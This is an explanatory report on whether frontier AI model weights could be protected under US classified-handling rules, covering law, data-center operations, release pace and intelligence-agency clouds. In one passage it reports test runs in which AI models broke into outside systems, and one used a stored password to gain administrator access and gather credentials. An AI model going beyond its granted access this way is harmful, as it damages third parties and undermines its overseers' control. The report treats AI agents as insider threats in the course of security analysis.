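# Classified Handling and Mass Deployment of AI Model Weights

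## What classified handling requires and what model weights are

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Classified information is material whose disclosure a government has judged harmful to national security. Governments protect it by keeping it in few places, limiting access to a few vetted people, and recording who has held it. As AI models became better at finding software flaws, and their developers began to warn that the models might help people build weapons, officials and researchers in the United States started to ask whether the weights of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) should be protected like military and intelligence secrets.

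A commercial frontier model seems poorly suited to classified handling. Its developer copies the weights to many data centers, large engineering teams work with them, new versions come out every few weeks, and hundreds of millions of people use the product.

### The file

A large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, works on tokens, which are short pieces of words. To answer a request, it turns each token into a list of numbers, multiplies those lists by a long series of large tables, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The numbers in the tables are the weights, and they are random before training. A training program gives the model text, measures how badly it predicted the next token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It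 repeats this over trillions of tokens. After training, the weights stay fixed, and running the model to answer requests, which is called inference, only reads them.

A model's file size is its number of weights times the bytes each weight takes up. A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Developers of closed models seldom publish the number of weights, so this calculation is only a rough guide for current models. In its study of how to secure weights, the US policy research organization RAND (2024) put frontier models in the terabytes and expected them to grow. Copying two terabytes takes about 27 minutes at ten gigabits a second, but about six months at one megabit a second. This is the reasoning behind egress limits, which cap how much data can leave a protected system. RAND says the large size of the weights helps defenders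 because it makes copying easier to monitor. The size does little to hinder someone with permission to move them. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative brought the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to Exponential View's *The classified frontier* (2026).

Making the file is the expensive part. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and by April 2026 Exponential View, a technology newsletter, was putting training runs in the billions. A rival reproducing the weights would also need the training data and the developer's improvements to the training method. A thief needs none of this, because the finished weights already contain the result. According to RAND, the thief still needs the architecture, which is the plan of how the tables connect, and computing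 power for inference. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the file, and RAND estimated the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of answers. Holding a file of this size in memory takes many high-end chips, and serving millions of customers would require data centers.

Someone who has a copy of the weights also doesn't need the developer's permission to use the model. A company that runs its model as a service can refuse requests, filter answers, watch for abuse and close accounts, because every request passes through its own machines. It loses those controls when someone runs a stolen copy elsewhere. Training leaves the model with some tendency to refuse requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train it away. The developer also can't recall a copy. RAND knew of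 one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked beyond recovery, and pointed to a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

### Levels, people, rooms and copies

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the basic US rules for classified information. As of July 2026, the implementing rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Classified National Security Information* (2010), was still based on that order.

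The order has three levels, based on the damage an official could reasonably expect from disclosure: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with written authority may classify something in the first place. They must be able to identify or describe the damage. An official in significant doubt should choose the lower level or leave the information unclassified. Each item carries its level, the classifier's identity, the reason and a date for declassification. The default is ten years if the official can't settle on an earlier date.

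A person can get access to classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. The finding of eligibility is what people usually mean by a clearance. Under the order, need to know means the executive branch has determined that the person requires specific information to perform or assist in a lawful governmental function, so even a Top Secret clearance is not enough by itself. A chatbot's customers could not qualify, because members of the public who want help with something like a tax return have no governmental function to perform.

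Agencies protect the most sensitive material with compartments, which are named subsets of secrets. Each has its own access list, in addition to the general clearance requirement. One legal form of compartment is the special access program. The White House order requires officials to keep these programs to an absolute minimum and to limit each to a "reasonably small" number of people. Officials may create one only if a statute requires it, or if the threat to specific information is exceptional and the normal criteria are insufficient.

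Under the *Storage* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, Top Secret material must be kept in an approved security container, a vault or a specially constructed open storage area, with extra controls. Intelligence from sensitive sources is kept in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room or building that the government has accredited after checking its walls, doors, alarms and soundproofing. People leave their phones outside. Computers that process such material run on networks with no connection to the public internet. A full air gap goes further and cuts every connection to outside networks, so data enters or leaves only when a person carries it.

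Two-person rules guard against insiders with security clearances by requiring two authorized people to act together before either can gain access. The US protects its nuclear weapons and most sensitive cryptographic keys this way, so a spy would need an accomplice or a colleague who was paying very little attention.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) limits the copying of classified information to the minimum that operations require and places every copy under the same controls as the original. One agency's strict rules, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, require a control officer to record the number and distribution of all Top Secret documents, including copies. A continuous chain of receipts must follow each document, someone must take an inventory at least once a year, and only the control officer or a deputy may destroy the documents. Such detailed records aren't required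 everywhere, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information controls* section makes them mandatory where technical, physical and personnel measures are not enough on their own.

These rules don't set a maximum number of copies. They limit copies to "the minimum that operations require," but an agency with a thousand servers that all need the same file could argue that a thousand copies is the minimum. The rules do impose requirements on each copy, so the total burden grows with every server.

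### Whether the government could classify a company's weights

The subject matter would fit easily under Executive Order 13526. The order's categories include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. A model that finds unknown flaws in operating systems relates to at least one of them.

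Ownership is the obstacle to classifying privately developed model weights. An official may classify only information that "is owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the US government. The order's definition of "information" repeats this test, so the order doesn't apply at all to a file that fails it. If a company trains a model with its own money, on its own or rented machines, for its own customers, it hasn't produced the weights for the government, and the government doesn't own them.

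The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting and Definitions* section defines the remaining term, "control", as the authority of the agency that originates information, or its successor, to regulate access to it. No agency originated a commercial model's weights, so it is hard to argue that a power to regulate AI companies, or to restrict their exports, amounts to control over the weights.

A company's weights could still come under the order with the company's consent. If an agency paid for a model, the weights would be information produced for the government. If an agency trained a commercial model further on classified documents, the new version could hold classified material in a new form. The order's rules on derivative classification, which extend a classification to new material made from classified information, would then give good grounds for classifying that version. Neither step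 would classify the original file on the company's servers. Under the order, contractors, licensees and grantees who create something they believe should be classified also protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide and still has to apply the ownership test.

A president could rewrite the order, as Obama did when he replaced his predecessors' version. But removing the ownership test would not achieve much on its own, because the order's sanctions fall on federal employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. A company that is none of these has no clearance to lose, and the government would need a statute to bind it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study by two researchers at AI safety organizations, similarly concludes that AI regulation in general would require Congress to pass new legislation empowering the agencies.

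One existing statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, does apply to private people. It makes certain information about nuclear weapons, known as Restricted Data, secret from the moment anyone creates it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that this applies equally to someone working in a government laboratory and to a student who worked the information out alone. The government tested this in 1979, when it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its writer had assembled from public sources and interviews. A district court granted the injunction, based on the government's argument that the danger lay in concepts nobody had previously disclosed together. The precedent is thin because another newspaper published the material, the government dropped the case, and no higher court ever ruled.

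Zhang and Henderson, who work on AI and law at Princeton, apply the doctrine to models. If nuclear secrets are embedded in the weights and the public can retrieve them, all the weights might be "born secret", or perhaps only those that carry the secrets. If the developer keeps the weights and can block the relevant answers, perhaps only the answers are born secret. Classifying only some of the weights would be hard in practice, because researchers can't yet read a large model well enough to tell which numbers hold which fact. The doctrine also covers only nuclear information, and the capability that alarmed Washington in 2026 was hacking.

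Patent law offers a third, narrower route. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can put a secrecy order on a patent application, which withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to reveal the invention. The Federation of American Scientists (2016), a research group that tracks government secrecy, found that most such orders cover inventions the government had sponsored, and counted 49 on private inventors in the 2016 fiscal year. Because these orders apply only to patent applications, a developer risks one by filing for a patent on a training method, but not by keeping its weights as a trade secret.

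If Congress did pass a law, it would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which would probably make weights easier to restrict than research. Mark and Scher think that weights probably aren't protected as speech, because they are instructions to a machine that no person reads or discusses, while the algorithms that engineers write and debate probably are. Classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, and the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. No court has ruled on the point, and Mark and Scher call the status of model development an open question.

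The government's actions in 2026 fit this reading of the law. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes a June order under which agencies would write a classified benchmarking process to decide which models merit a voluntary review before release. The models themselves were not classified. Under its own terms, the order could not be used as a basis for mandatory pre-clearance. When the government wanted two Anthropic models withdrawn later that month, it used an export control.

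### The dispute

The best-known call for government-grade secrecy is *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argued that AI companies' security would not stop a determined state, and that China would take both the weights and the methods for making them. He proposed measures from classified work: air-gapped data centers with the physical security of a military base, researchers working inside SCIFs, clearances and constant monitoring for staff, and sign-off by several people before code could run. He also wanted the same security for the machines that serve customers as for those that train the model, which is the hardest of his demands to meet and has become little easier since.

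Later proposals took up parts of the program. Mark and Scher describe two policies as sound, without urging that they take priority: government approval before a developer releases a model, and classification of dangerous AI research on the model of the Atomic Energy Act. They expect that an approval regime would need air gaps and measures against theft. Their best example for secrecy comes from before the Manhattan Project, when physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, withheld several papers from publication, including one with a measurement implying that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, turned to heavy water instead and never had enough of it. The example strongly supports keeping methods secret. It is weaker support for keeping weights secret, because the physicists had no customers who needed the graphite result every day, and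 because a thief can run a stolen model without understanding how it was built.

By June 2026, CIA head John Ratcliffe had likened the capabilities of frontier models to "digital nuclear weapons", as reported in The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. He was defending the administration's controls on release and did not ask for the weights to be classified.

Opponents raise several objections to classified handling, the simplest being that it would stop developers from serving their models to customers. A model that customers can reach through the internet is not air-gapped. RAND wants far more security but acknowledges that customers need models available online at all hours, which limits how far a commercial developer can isolate them.

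Another complaint is delay. The venture capitalist David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the shortening of the voluntary review in the June 2026 order from 90 days to 30, arguing that companies could then comply without holding back releases. "In the AI race, every day counts," he wrote, as Federal News Network reports. He was discussing a review of finished models, whereas clearances and compartments would affect the daily work of making them, which requires researchers and engineers to share many details. RAND notes that far more people have to know a model's architecture than have to read its weights in full.

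The broadest objection is that securing the weights protects the wrong thing. Exponential View argues that frontier weights are hard to create but easy to spread, and that their capability is even easier to obtain through ordinary use. A rival can ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation, without access to the weights. The newsletter concludes that containment is no longer feasible. Zhang and Henderson make a milder argument about nuclear information. They suggest that if an average person's AI model could reconstruct a bomb design from public sources, governments might do better to focus on what happens downstream of the information.

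Exponential View's conclusion goes further than its evidence. By its own account, distillation only lets a rival approximate a stronger system, and the rival still has to pay for training. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model immediately, without its safeguards. The fact that rivals can copy some of a model's capability through ordinary access is a reason to guard that access, but hardly a reason to leave the weights unprotected.

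### Holding, using, and four points of comparison

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing holding the weights with using the model. Holding the weights means having the file, or enough access to copy it. Using the model means sending it text and getting text back, while the file stays on someone else's machine. Classified documents don't allow this separation, because a person who has read a document has, for most purposes, taken its contents. The White House order defines access as the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information, and someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe gains no knowledge of its weights. Under that definition, a government could in principle treat the weights as secret while the public used the model. Some of the model's answers might still need protection, such as those to nuclear questions.

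Whether anyone could run such an arrangement depends on four quantities.

Each copy of classified model weights needs a secure location and the same controls as the original, and a mass service needs copies at every site where it answers requests.

People count as having access if they can reach the weights file or change the systems that hold it. Each would have to hold a clearance and have a need to know, and compartments work only while few people have access.

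The rate of change is how often new versions of the weights and the software around them come out. Each new version of a Top Secret model would have to be marked, logged, distributed and eventually destroyed, and accredited systems change slowly because someone has to approve the changes. The ten-year default for classification suits secrets that stay valuable much longer than a model its developer may replace next month.

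A million people can use a model without having access to the file that contains its weights, because they only exchange text with the model. But serving them requires the protected machines to continuously accept messages from outside and send back answers, through a connection that an attacker can also try to use.

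## The sites, staff, updates and users of a frontier model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published enough about its operations to allow rough estimates of the number of copies, staff, releases and users. Most of these figures come from its September 2025 engineering report on three faults in its service and the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its stock market listing. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a better example of how many users one developer can have.

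### From checkpoint to screen

During training, the training program periodically saves the weights to a file, so that a chip failure loses hours of work instead of weeks. Engineers call each saved copy a checkpoint. A long run produces many checkpoints, and the late ones are worth nearly as much to a thief as the last. The working weights, which the program reads and rewrites at every step, are spread unencrypted across the memory of thousands of chips, because chips can't do this arithmetic on encrypted numbers at a useful speed. The engineers who run the job and the administrators of the cluster can usually read them too, unless the developer has built something to stop them.

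This first stage, pre-training, produces a model that can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In further training, engineers show it examples of good answers. They also have it attempt tasks such as repairing a program, then score the attempts automatically and shift the weights towards whatever scored well. Producing the attempts is inference, so copies of the unfinished model run alongside the training program and receive updated weights during training. Several teams may work from the same checkpoint at once.

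Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, said that developers sometimes still kept weights outside the data center, on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected the practice to become less common. She co-leads a task force that wants US companies to be able to reach Security Level 5, the highest of RAND's levels of weight security. Her remark was informal and dates from May 2025, so it is poor evidence of where the weights are now.

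Testers also work with the model, but most never need the file containing its weights. A team or paid outside company measuring whether a model can write malware can send it text and study the answers. Researchers who study what the numbers inside a model represent need the weights, or at least a machine that displays the model's internal calculations.

Engineers then convert the model for the machines that will serve it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) lists three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each needs its own adjustments, for example to how the weights are divided between chips and how precisely each number is stored. One release therefore becomes several versions, which the company tries to keep equivalent.

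Conversion is delicate enough that people have to work closely with the running model. Claude picks each token from a list of probabilities that several chips calculate together. On TPUs, the model's code did this at 16-bit precision, but the compiler, which translates that code for the chip, had raised some operations to 32 bits. The chips' results could then differ on which token ranked first, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped from the list. Anthropic worked around the problem with a patch in December 2024. Removing the patch in August 2025 exposed a second fault, in a shortcut for finding the top tokens. This fault appeared or disappeared depending on factors such as whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic's engineers eventually sent the compiler's engineers a short program that reproduced it. The compiler's engineers could help without access to the weights,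 although their compiler produces the code that handles Claude's weights on every TPU.

The converted weights go out to the data centers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides such a center into storage, computing, access and management zones. A release arrives in storage, where the developer can keep it encrypted. When the serving program starts, it decrypts the weights and loads them through the host computer's memory into the fast memory beside the accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. Users' requests enter through the access zone, which does much more here than in a scientific supercomputer center, and administrators configure all of this from the management zone. The draft adds that the storage system may share models with outside parties.

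Once in accelerator memory, the weights stay there for as long as the service runs. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that they are stored as plaintext because the chips must reread them for each new token. Even confidential computing, which uses protected hardware to shut out unauthorized software, restricts access to this memory but does not encrypt it. At this stage the serving software and the drivers beneath it handle readable weights, and the developer's operations staff may be able to reach them. Someone with enough skill and physical possession of the machines, which usually belong to a cloud company, might also be able to.

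However, no single chip holds the whole model, so someone who read out one chip's memory would get only part of it. Anthropic said in 2025 that its models needed tens of chips or more. This is consistent with simple arithmetic, since a two-terabyte model would fill twenty chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each.

Monitoring a deployed model mostly means watching text and error rates, which doesn't require access to the weights. Anthropic's engineers first release a change to a small "canary" group of users and look for problems. Privacy rules limit when they may read conversations, and the company admits that this slowed its diagnosis of problems in 2025. It deployed a fix for misdirected requests on September 4 of that year, completing the rollout on its own platform and Google's cloud by September 16 and on Amazon's by September 18.

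Developers usually keep serving an old model for a while after releasing a new one, because business customers build products around a particular version and need time to move. The three faults of 2025 affected, or may have affected, five Claude models that Anthropic was serving at the same time. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup based on the developers' pages, gives November 9, 2027, as the earliest retirement date for a model that came out in November 2026. The developer has to guard that model's weights until at least then, along with those of every successor it releases.

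### Why training gathers and inference spreads

During training, each group of chips computes how the weights should change for its own share of the text, and all the groups must combine their results before any can take the next step. This happens many thousands of times, and slow links between distant sites would leave expensive chips idle, so developers keep the chips close together. During inference, each copy of the model runs on tens of chips and can answer a customer without exchanging anything with the other copies. A developer can therefore put copies wherever it finds power and chips, preferably near the users.

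In April 2026, Anthropic said it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers by satellite, expected Amazon's largest campus alone to hold just under a million of them. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon that month secured up to five gigawatts of new capacity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors, and provided for more inference in Asia and Europe. By then, customers could use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

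Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists large contracts with Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, SpaceX, AMD, Nscale, Lambda and Broadcom. Some of these suppliers, such as AMD and Broadcom, design chips, so the list doesn't show which sites hold the weights. The company that sells access to a model also may not be the one that runs it. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that Google Cloud has one version managed by Anthropic and another managed by Google, while Anthropic hosts the version in Microsoft's Foundry service. Forlini's (2026) *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* reports that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers, which would put some of the machines under the developer's direct physical control.

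If half of the million Trainium2 chips were serving customers in April 2026, and each copy took a hundred chips, they would have held 5,000 copies, divided among several models, before counting any Nvidia or Google chips. Both assumptions are guesses, but changing either by a factor of five still leaves at least a thousand copies. The number of buildings matters more for physical security, since a thousand copies on one campus can share a fence and guards. The number of copies matters for record-keeping, at least under the strictest rules for Top Secret documents. Software could inventory 5,000 copies every hour, but a control officer with a chain of receipts could not, particularly when programs create and delete copies as demand changes.

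Jain and colleagues, who propose a defense for the inference stage, consider that stage the high-risk one. They argue that during training the weights keep changing and remain on a few tightly managed clusters, while during inference the finished weights stay for long periods on hardware that other companies own, sometimes next to machines working for other customers. They are right about the locations, but staff need more direct access to the weights during training. Researchers have to change the weights, inspect them and go back to old checkpoints, whereas an operations engineer can run a serving cluster without opening the weight file.

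Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training a new frontier base model by more than a month while it strengthened its protections against weight theft. Anthropic warned in the same filing that pauses could reduce its revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

### The pace of releases

Anthropic released at least seven Claude models between June 9 and November 9, 2026, an average of one every 25 or 26 days. These include the June release in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) and the latest one in its *Announcements*.

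| Model | Release date in 2026 | Days since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 9 | |
| Sonnet 5 | June 30 | 21 |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | 24 |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | 39 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | 21 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | 6 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 42 |

The true count is probably higher, since Goel also mentions a Claude Haiku 5.5. Other developers release models at a similar pace. TecAdmin dates OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to November 17, and three Google models to between November 10 and 18. Counting Fable 5.2, three companies released six new models in ten days. Some of these may reuse much of an earlier model's training, but each is still a new file to mark and log.

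The surrounding software changes even faster. The faults of August 2025 began or grew worse on August 5, 25, 26 and 29, and on at least three of those dates Anthropic had just deployed a change. One was a routine adjustment to how the system distributes requests. These dates don't include changes that caused no faults. Requiring an accrediting official to approve every change would probably have prevented some of the faults, but it would also have delayed the repairs.

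The table counts Fable and Mythos once because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is on general sale, while Mythos, which helps with more requests about hacking and biology, is available only to organizations in Anthropic's access programs. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the company describing the November versions in similar terms. If most of the safeguards are filters around the model, limiting who may use Mythos does not limit where its weights are stored, because every cluster that serves Fable also holds the weights a thief would need to run something close to Mythos.

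### Users

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Anthropic's figures are harder to compare because many of its customers are businesses with users of their own. In April 2026, more than 100,000 customers were running Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, and Claude is also available in other ways.

Demand determines how many copies of the weights the developer makes. Anthropic acknowledged in April that a surge of consumers had made its service slower and less reliable at busy hours, and promised new capacity within three months. A fixed cap on copies, such as a government might set for a secret document, would have left those customers waiting.

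Some customers use the model's answers in ways the developer forbids. Mint reports Anthropic's estimate that between 5% and 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. According to the newspaper, these customers probably include AI developers training their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. The estimate covers violations of every kind, so it is at best a loose upper limit on the revenue from distillation, and it leaves out free accounts.

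### Staff, and the agents that work beside them

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. That is a net gain of about 200 people a month. If a government had required clearances for every employee, it would have had to investigate newcomers at that rate, as well as existing staff.

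The developer's total headcount is a very loose ceiling on the number of employees with access to the weights, because it includes salespeople and others whose jobs don't involve them. It also leaves out cloud companies' technicians and chip makers' engineers, some of whom work on the machines or software that handle the weights. A count for classified purposes would have to be done job by job.

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, complicate that count. Anthropic uses its own on a large scale. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Claude also runs experiments, processes training data and automates evaluations, so it now contributes to most of the steps that turn a checkpoint into a product. The value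 of this internal use, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September. According to Anthropic, quoted by NDTV Profit, a team of agents moved a critical production service from one programming language to another.

This does not prove that agents can open the weights file. An agent, like a customer, doesn't need to hold the model's weights. It works through the accounts and commands that engineers give it, and they could deny it access to the file. But an agent that edits the serving software changes the systems that hold the weights, which would count as access if a person did it. Engineers review the edits, but they have a lot to read, since the average amount of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 figure.

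An agent can also gain more access while it works. Hindustan Times describes cybersecurity tests in which four Anthropic models got into real outside systems because a testing partner had left an internet connection on. One of them, stuck on an impossible task, found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organization's system, and collected more credentials there. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were deliberately trying to escape human oversight. The episode is good evidence that a list of permissions from the start of a task may be out of date by the end. But tests of this kind encourage a model to break into things, and the systems weren't Anthropic's own, so it is weak evidence about agents doing ordinary engineering work.

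Thiergart argues that developers should treat AI models as a new type of insider threat. The usual safeguards against insiders don't suit AI models well. A background investigation looks into debts, travel and foreign contacts, which an agent doesn't have. Compartments also wouldn't stay small for long if each agent counted as a member. Goel reports that Anthropic built Fable 5.2 to coordinate more than 1,000 agents at a time, which is more than the number of people it employed at the end of 2024.

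## The intelligence agencies' commercial clouds

US intelligence agencies have run Top Secret work on a commercial cloud since 2014. A cloud company rents out computers, storage and software in its large data centers, and each customer uses as much as it needs at the time. Amazon built the agencies a closed-off version of its public cloud, and the CIA and the Pentagon later brought in its competitors. These clouds run at several sites, serve many agencies and regularly get new software, which makes them the nearest precedent for running something as large and changeable as a frontier model under classified rules.

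### The CIA's contract with Amazon

In June 2012 the CIA invited bids for a contract called Commercial Cloud Services, or C2S. The winner would install a copy of its existing public cloud on government premises, modify it where necessary, and operate it for the whole intelligence community, according to *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), a ruling by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints about federal contracts. Amazon normally offered computing over the internet from its own buildings. According to *CIA faulted for choosing Amazon over IBM on cloud contract* (2013), Amazon executives had previously argued that private clouds like the one the CIA wanted were not real clouds.

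The CIA also wanted auto-scaling, in which the system automatically adds computers when an application gets busy and releases them afterward. Without it, an agency has to predict its busiest hour and reserve machines in advance. IBM seemed to admit in its final proposal that its public cloud couldn't do this for applications the agencies had written themselves, and the CIA rated IBM's demonstration "marginal". A public AI service also needs auto-scaling, because the number of running copies of a model rises and falls with demand.

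The CIA's evaluators put the price of the setup work and a set of sample orders at $93.9 million for IBM and $148.1 million for Amazon. They decided that Amazon's better technology was worth the difference, and the CIA and Amazon signed the contract on February 14, 2013.

Under the terms that GAO set out, the contract's $600 million ceiling covered only the base period, which consisted of 270 days to get the system running and four years of orders. Two options could add another five years. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States* (2013) counts the base period as five years, which brings the total to ten. Press reports such as Washington Technology's *IBM wins first round in CIA battle with Amazon* (2013) described the contract as reportedly a ten-year, $600 million deal, wrongly applying the base period's ceiling to all ten years. The ceiling is also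 a poor guide to what the CIA paid, since Amazon's proposal guaranteed the company a minimum of only $25 million.

IBM complained to GAO twelve days after the signing, and in June GAO upheld two of its objections. One concerned a clause requiring bidders to certify that they would try to keep any software they provided free of viruses. In the final negotiations, the CIA let Amazon limit this promise to software that Amazon had developed and provided itself. GAO ruled that the CIA should have treated the bidders equally. Amazon sued, and in October the court ruled in its favor, finding that the clause was redundant and that IBM had no chance of winning the contract. Much of a cloud comes from other companies, and Amazon did not want to vouch for their software, even to the CIA.

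According to Amazon, its Top Secret-East region opened in 2014 and was the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. A region is a group of data centers that can take over for one another if one fails. A Secret region followed in 2017. Between 2018 and 2025, Amazon added a second region at each level, Top Secret-West and Secret-West. It also has two GovCloud regions, the first from 2011, for sensitive but unclassified government work.

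### The contracts that followed

In November 2020 the CIA replaced its single cloud supplier with five. Nextgov's *CIA Awards Secret Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Contract* (2020) lists them as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM. Under the contract, called Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), the companies compete for individual orders that the CIA places for itself and 16 other agencies, at classification levels up to Top Secret.

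It is hard to establish how much the CIA has spent through C2E. Procurement documents from 2019 mentioned "tens of billions" of dollars over about 15 years. C4ISRNET's *CIA awards intel community's cloud contract to several vendors* (2020) reports that the agency declined to confirm the vendors or the value. The draft terms had a five-year base period and two five-year options. If the CIA kept to those terms, the first period ended in late 2025 and C2E is now in its second.

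The Pentagon has published far more about its counterpart, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, or JWCC. *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability* (Lopez, 2022) announced Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as the suppliers in December 2022. They share a ceiling of $9 billion. Forrester's *The DoD Announces The Winners For Its $9B JWCC Contract* says the contracts end in June 2028 and that the Pentagon didn't invite IBM to bid.

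Orders grew quickly. In August 2023, *Orders flooding in on Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract* (Defense News, 2023) reported 13 orders worth just over $200 million across their lifetimes. MeriTalk (2025) put the total at $2.7 billion. George Lamb, a Pentagon official responsible for cloud modernization, said about half was for unclassified work, 30% for classified work and 10% for Top Secret operations. These shares are approximate, since they add up to only 90%, but they imply roughly $1.1 billion for everything classified. A few months later, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which manages the contract, put total orders at $3.9 billion (Perez, *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders*).

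JWCC was still active in June 2026, when the Navy announced orders under it, according to DVIDS's *Department of the Navy announces cloud computing task orders* (2026). OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026) describes a $398 million order for two and a half years of service, on which Amazon was the only bidder. The order is worth almost twice as much as the contract's first 13 orders combined.

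The replacement for JWCC is late. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon planned to invite bids in the first quarter of 2026. But *JWCC UCM Industry Query on XaaS* (2026) shows that in May DISA was still putting questions to industry and had renamed the project. By August, the procurement service SamSearch gave August 24 as the planned date in *DISA to Release JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace Solicitation on August 24* (2026). In its *2025 Forecast To Industry* (2025), DISA expected to choose the winners between April and June 2027.

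### Inside a classified region

The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* is the fullest public description of what such a cloud has to do. It is the technical part of the JWCC contract and binds all four suppliers. The CIA's requirements may differ, but Amazon's pages suggest the same general arrangement.

Within 18 months of the award, each supplier had to offer at least three data centers at every classification level. Two of these had to be at least 400 miles apart and on separate power grids. A classified data center may stand on the same site as an unclassified one if it has its own government approval. This matters for AI companies because the two could share some of the land, power and guards.

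AWS, Amazon's cloud division, promises "complete physical and network isolation" for the Top Secret regions. In practice, the regions are isolated from the internet and from Amazon's public cloud, but customers can reach them over dedicated lines from suitable networks of their own. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have secret networks for this purpose, so an analyst with a clearance can work from an approved office in another city.

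The people who run the cloud need clearances, and under the JWCC contract they must generally be US citizens. Staff who support the Secret cloud need a Secret clearance, and staff who support the Top Secret cloud need a Top Secret clearance and eligibility for sensitive compartmented information. The government repeats the background investigation every ten years for Secret staff and every six for Top Secret staff. Amazon keeps cleared US citizens on duty day and night.

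All these rules apply to people who work on the contract, but most of the software comes from engineers who write it for the public cloud and do not need clearances. A large part of the appeal is that the government gets the work of a large commercial engineering staff and has to investigate only the people who operate its own copy.

Before an agency can use a service, a senior "authorizing official" must accept it and take formal responsibility for running it at a tolerable level of risk. Intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 503, while the Pentagon has its own scale, on which Secret is Impact Level 6. AWS lists both the directive and Impact Level 6 for its Secret regions. The Pentagon reviews the underlying cloud service once and gives it a provisional authorization, which each Pentagon office can then rely on when approving its own application.

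The approval also requires suppliers to let teams certified by the National Security Agency attack the cloud at times and places the Pentagon chooses. The attackers play outsiders, insiders, and what the contract calls nearsiders, people who can touch the hardware but have no login to the data. A technician who replaces disks would be one example. The Pentagon holds its own encryption keys, so it can make stored data unreadable by destroying the key, without the supplier's help.

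New software has to cross from the unclassified side through cross-domain solutions, which the suppliers provide. These systems pass data in one direction between networks of different classification levels and limit what can come through with it. The contract divides the cloud into a management plane, which the supplier uses to run the cloud and customers cannot access, and a production plane, where customers do their work. In a later version of the requirements, the Department of Defense (2024) asks for transfer from less secret to more secret networks in both planes, but for transfer in the other direction only in the production plane.

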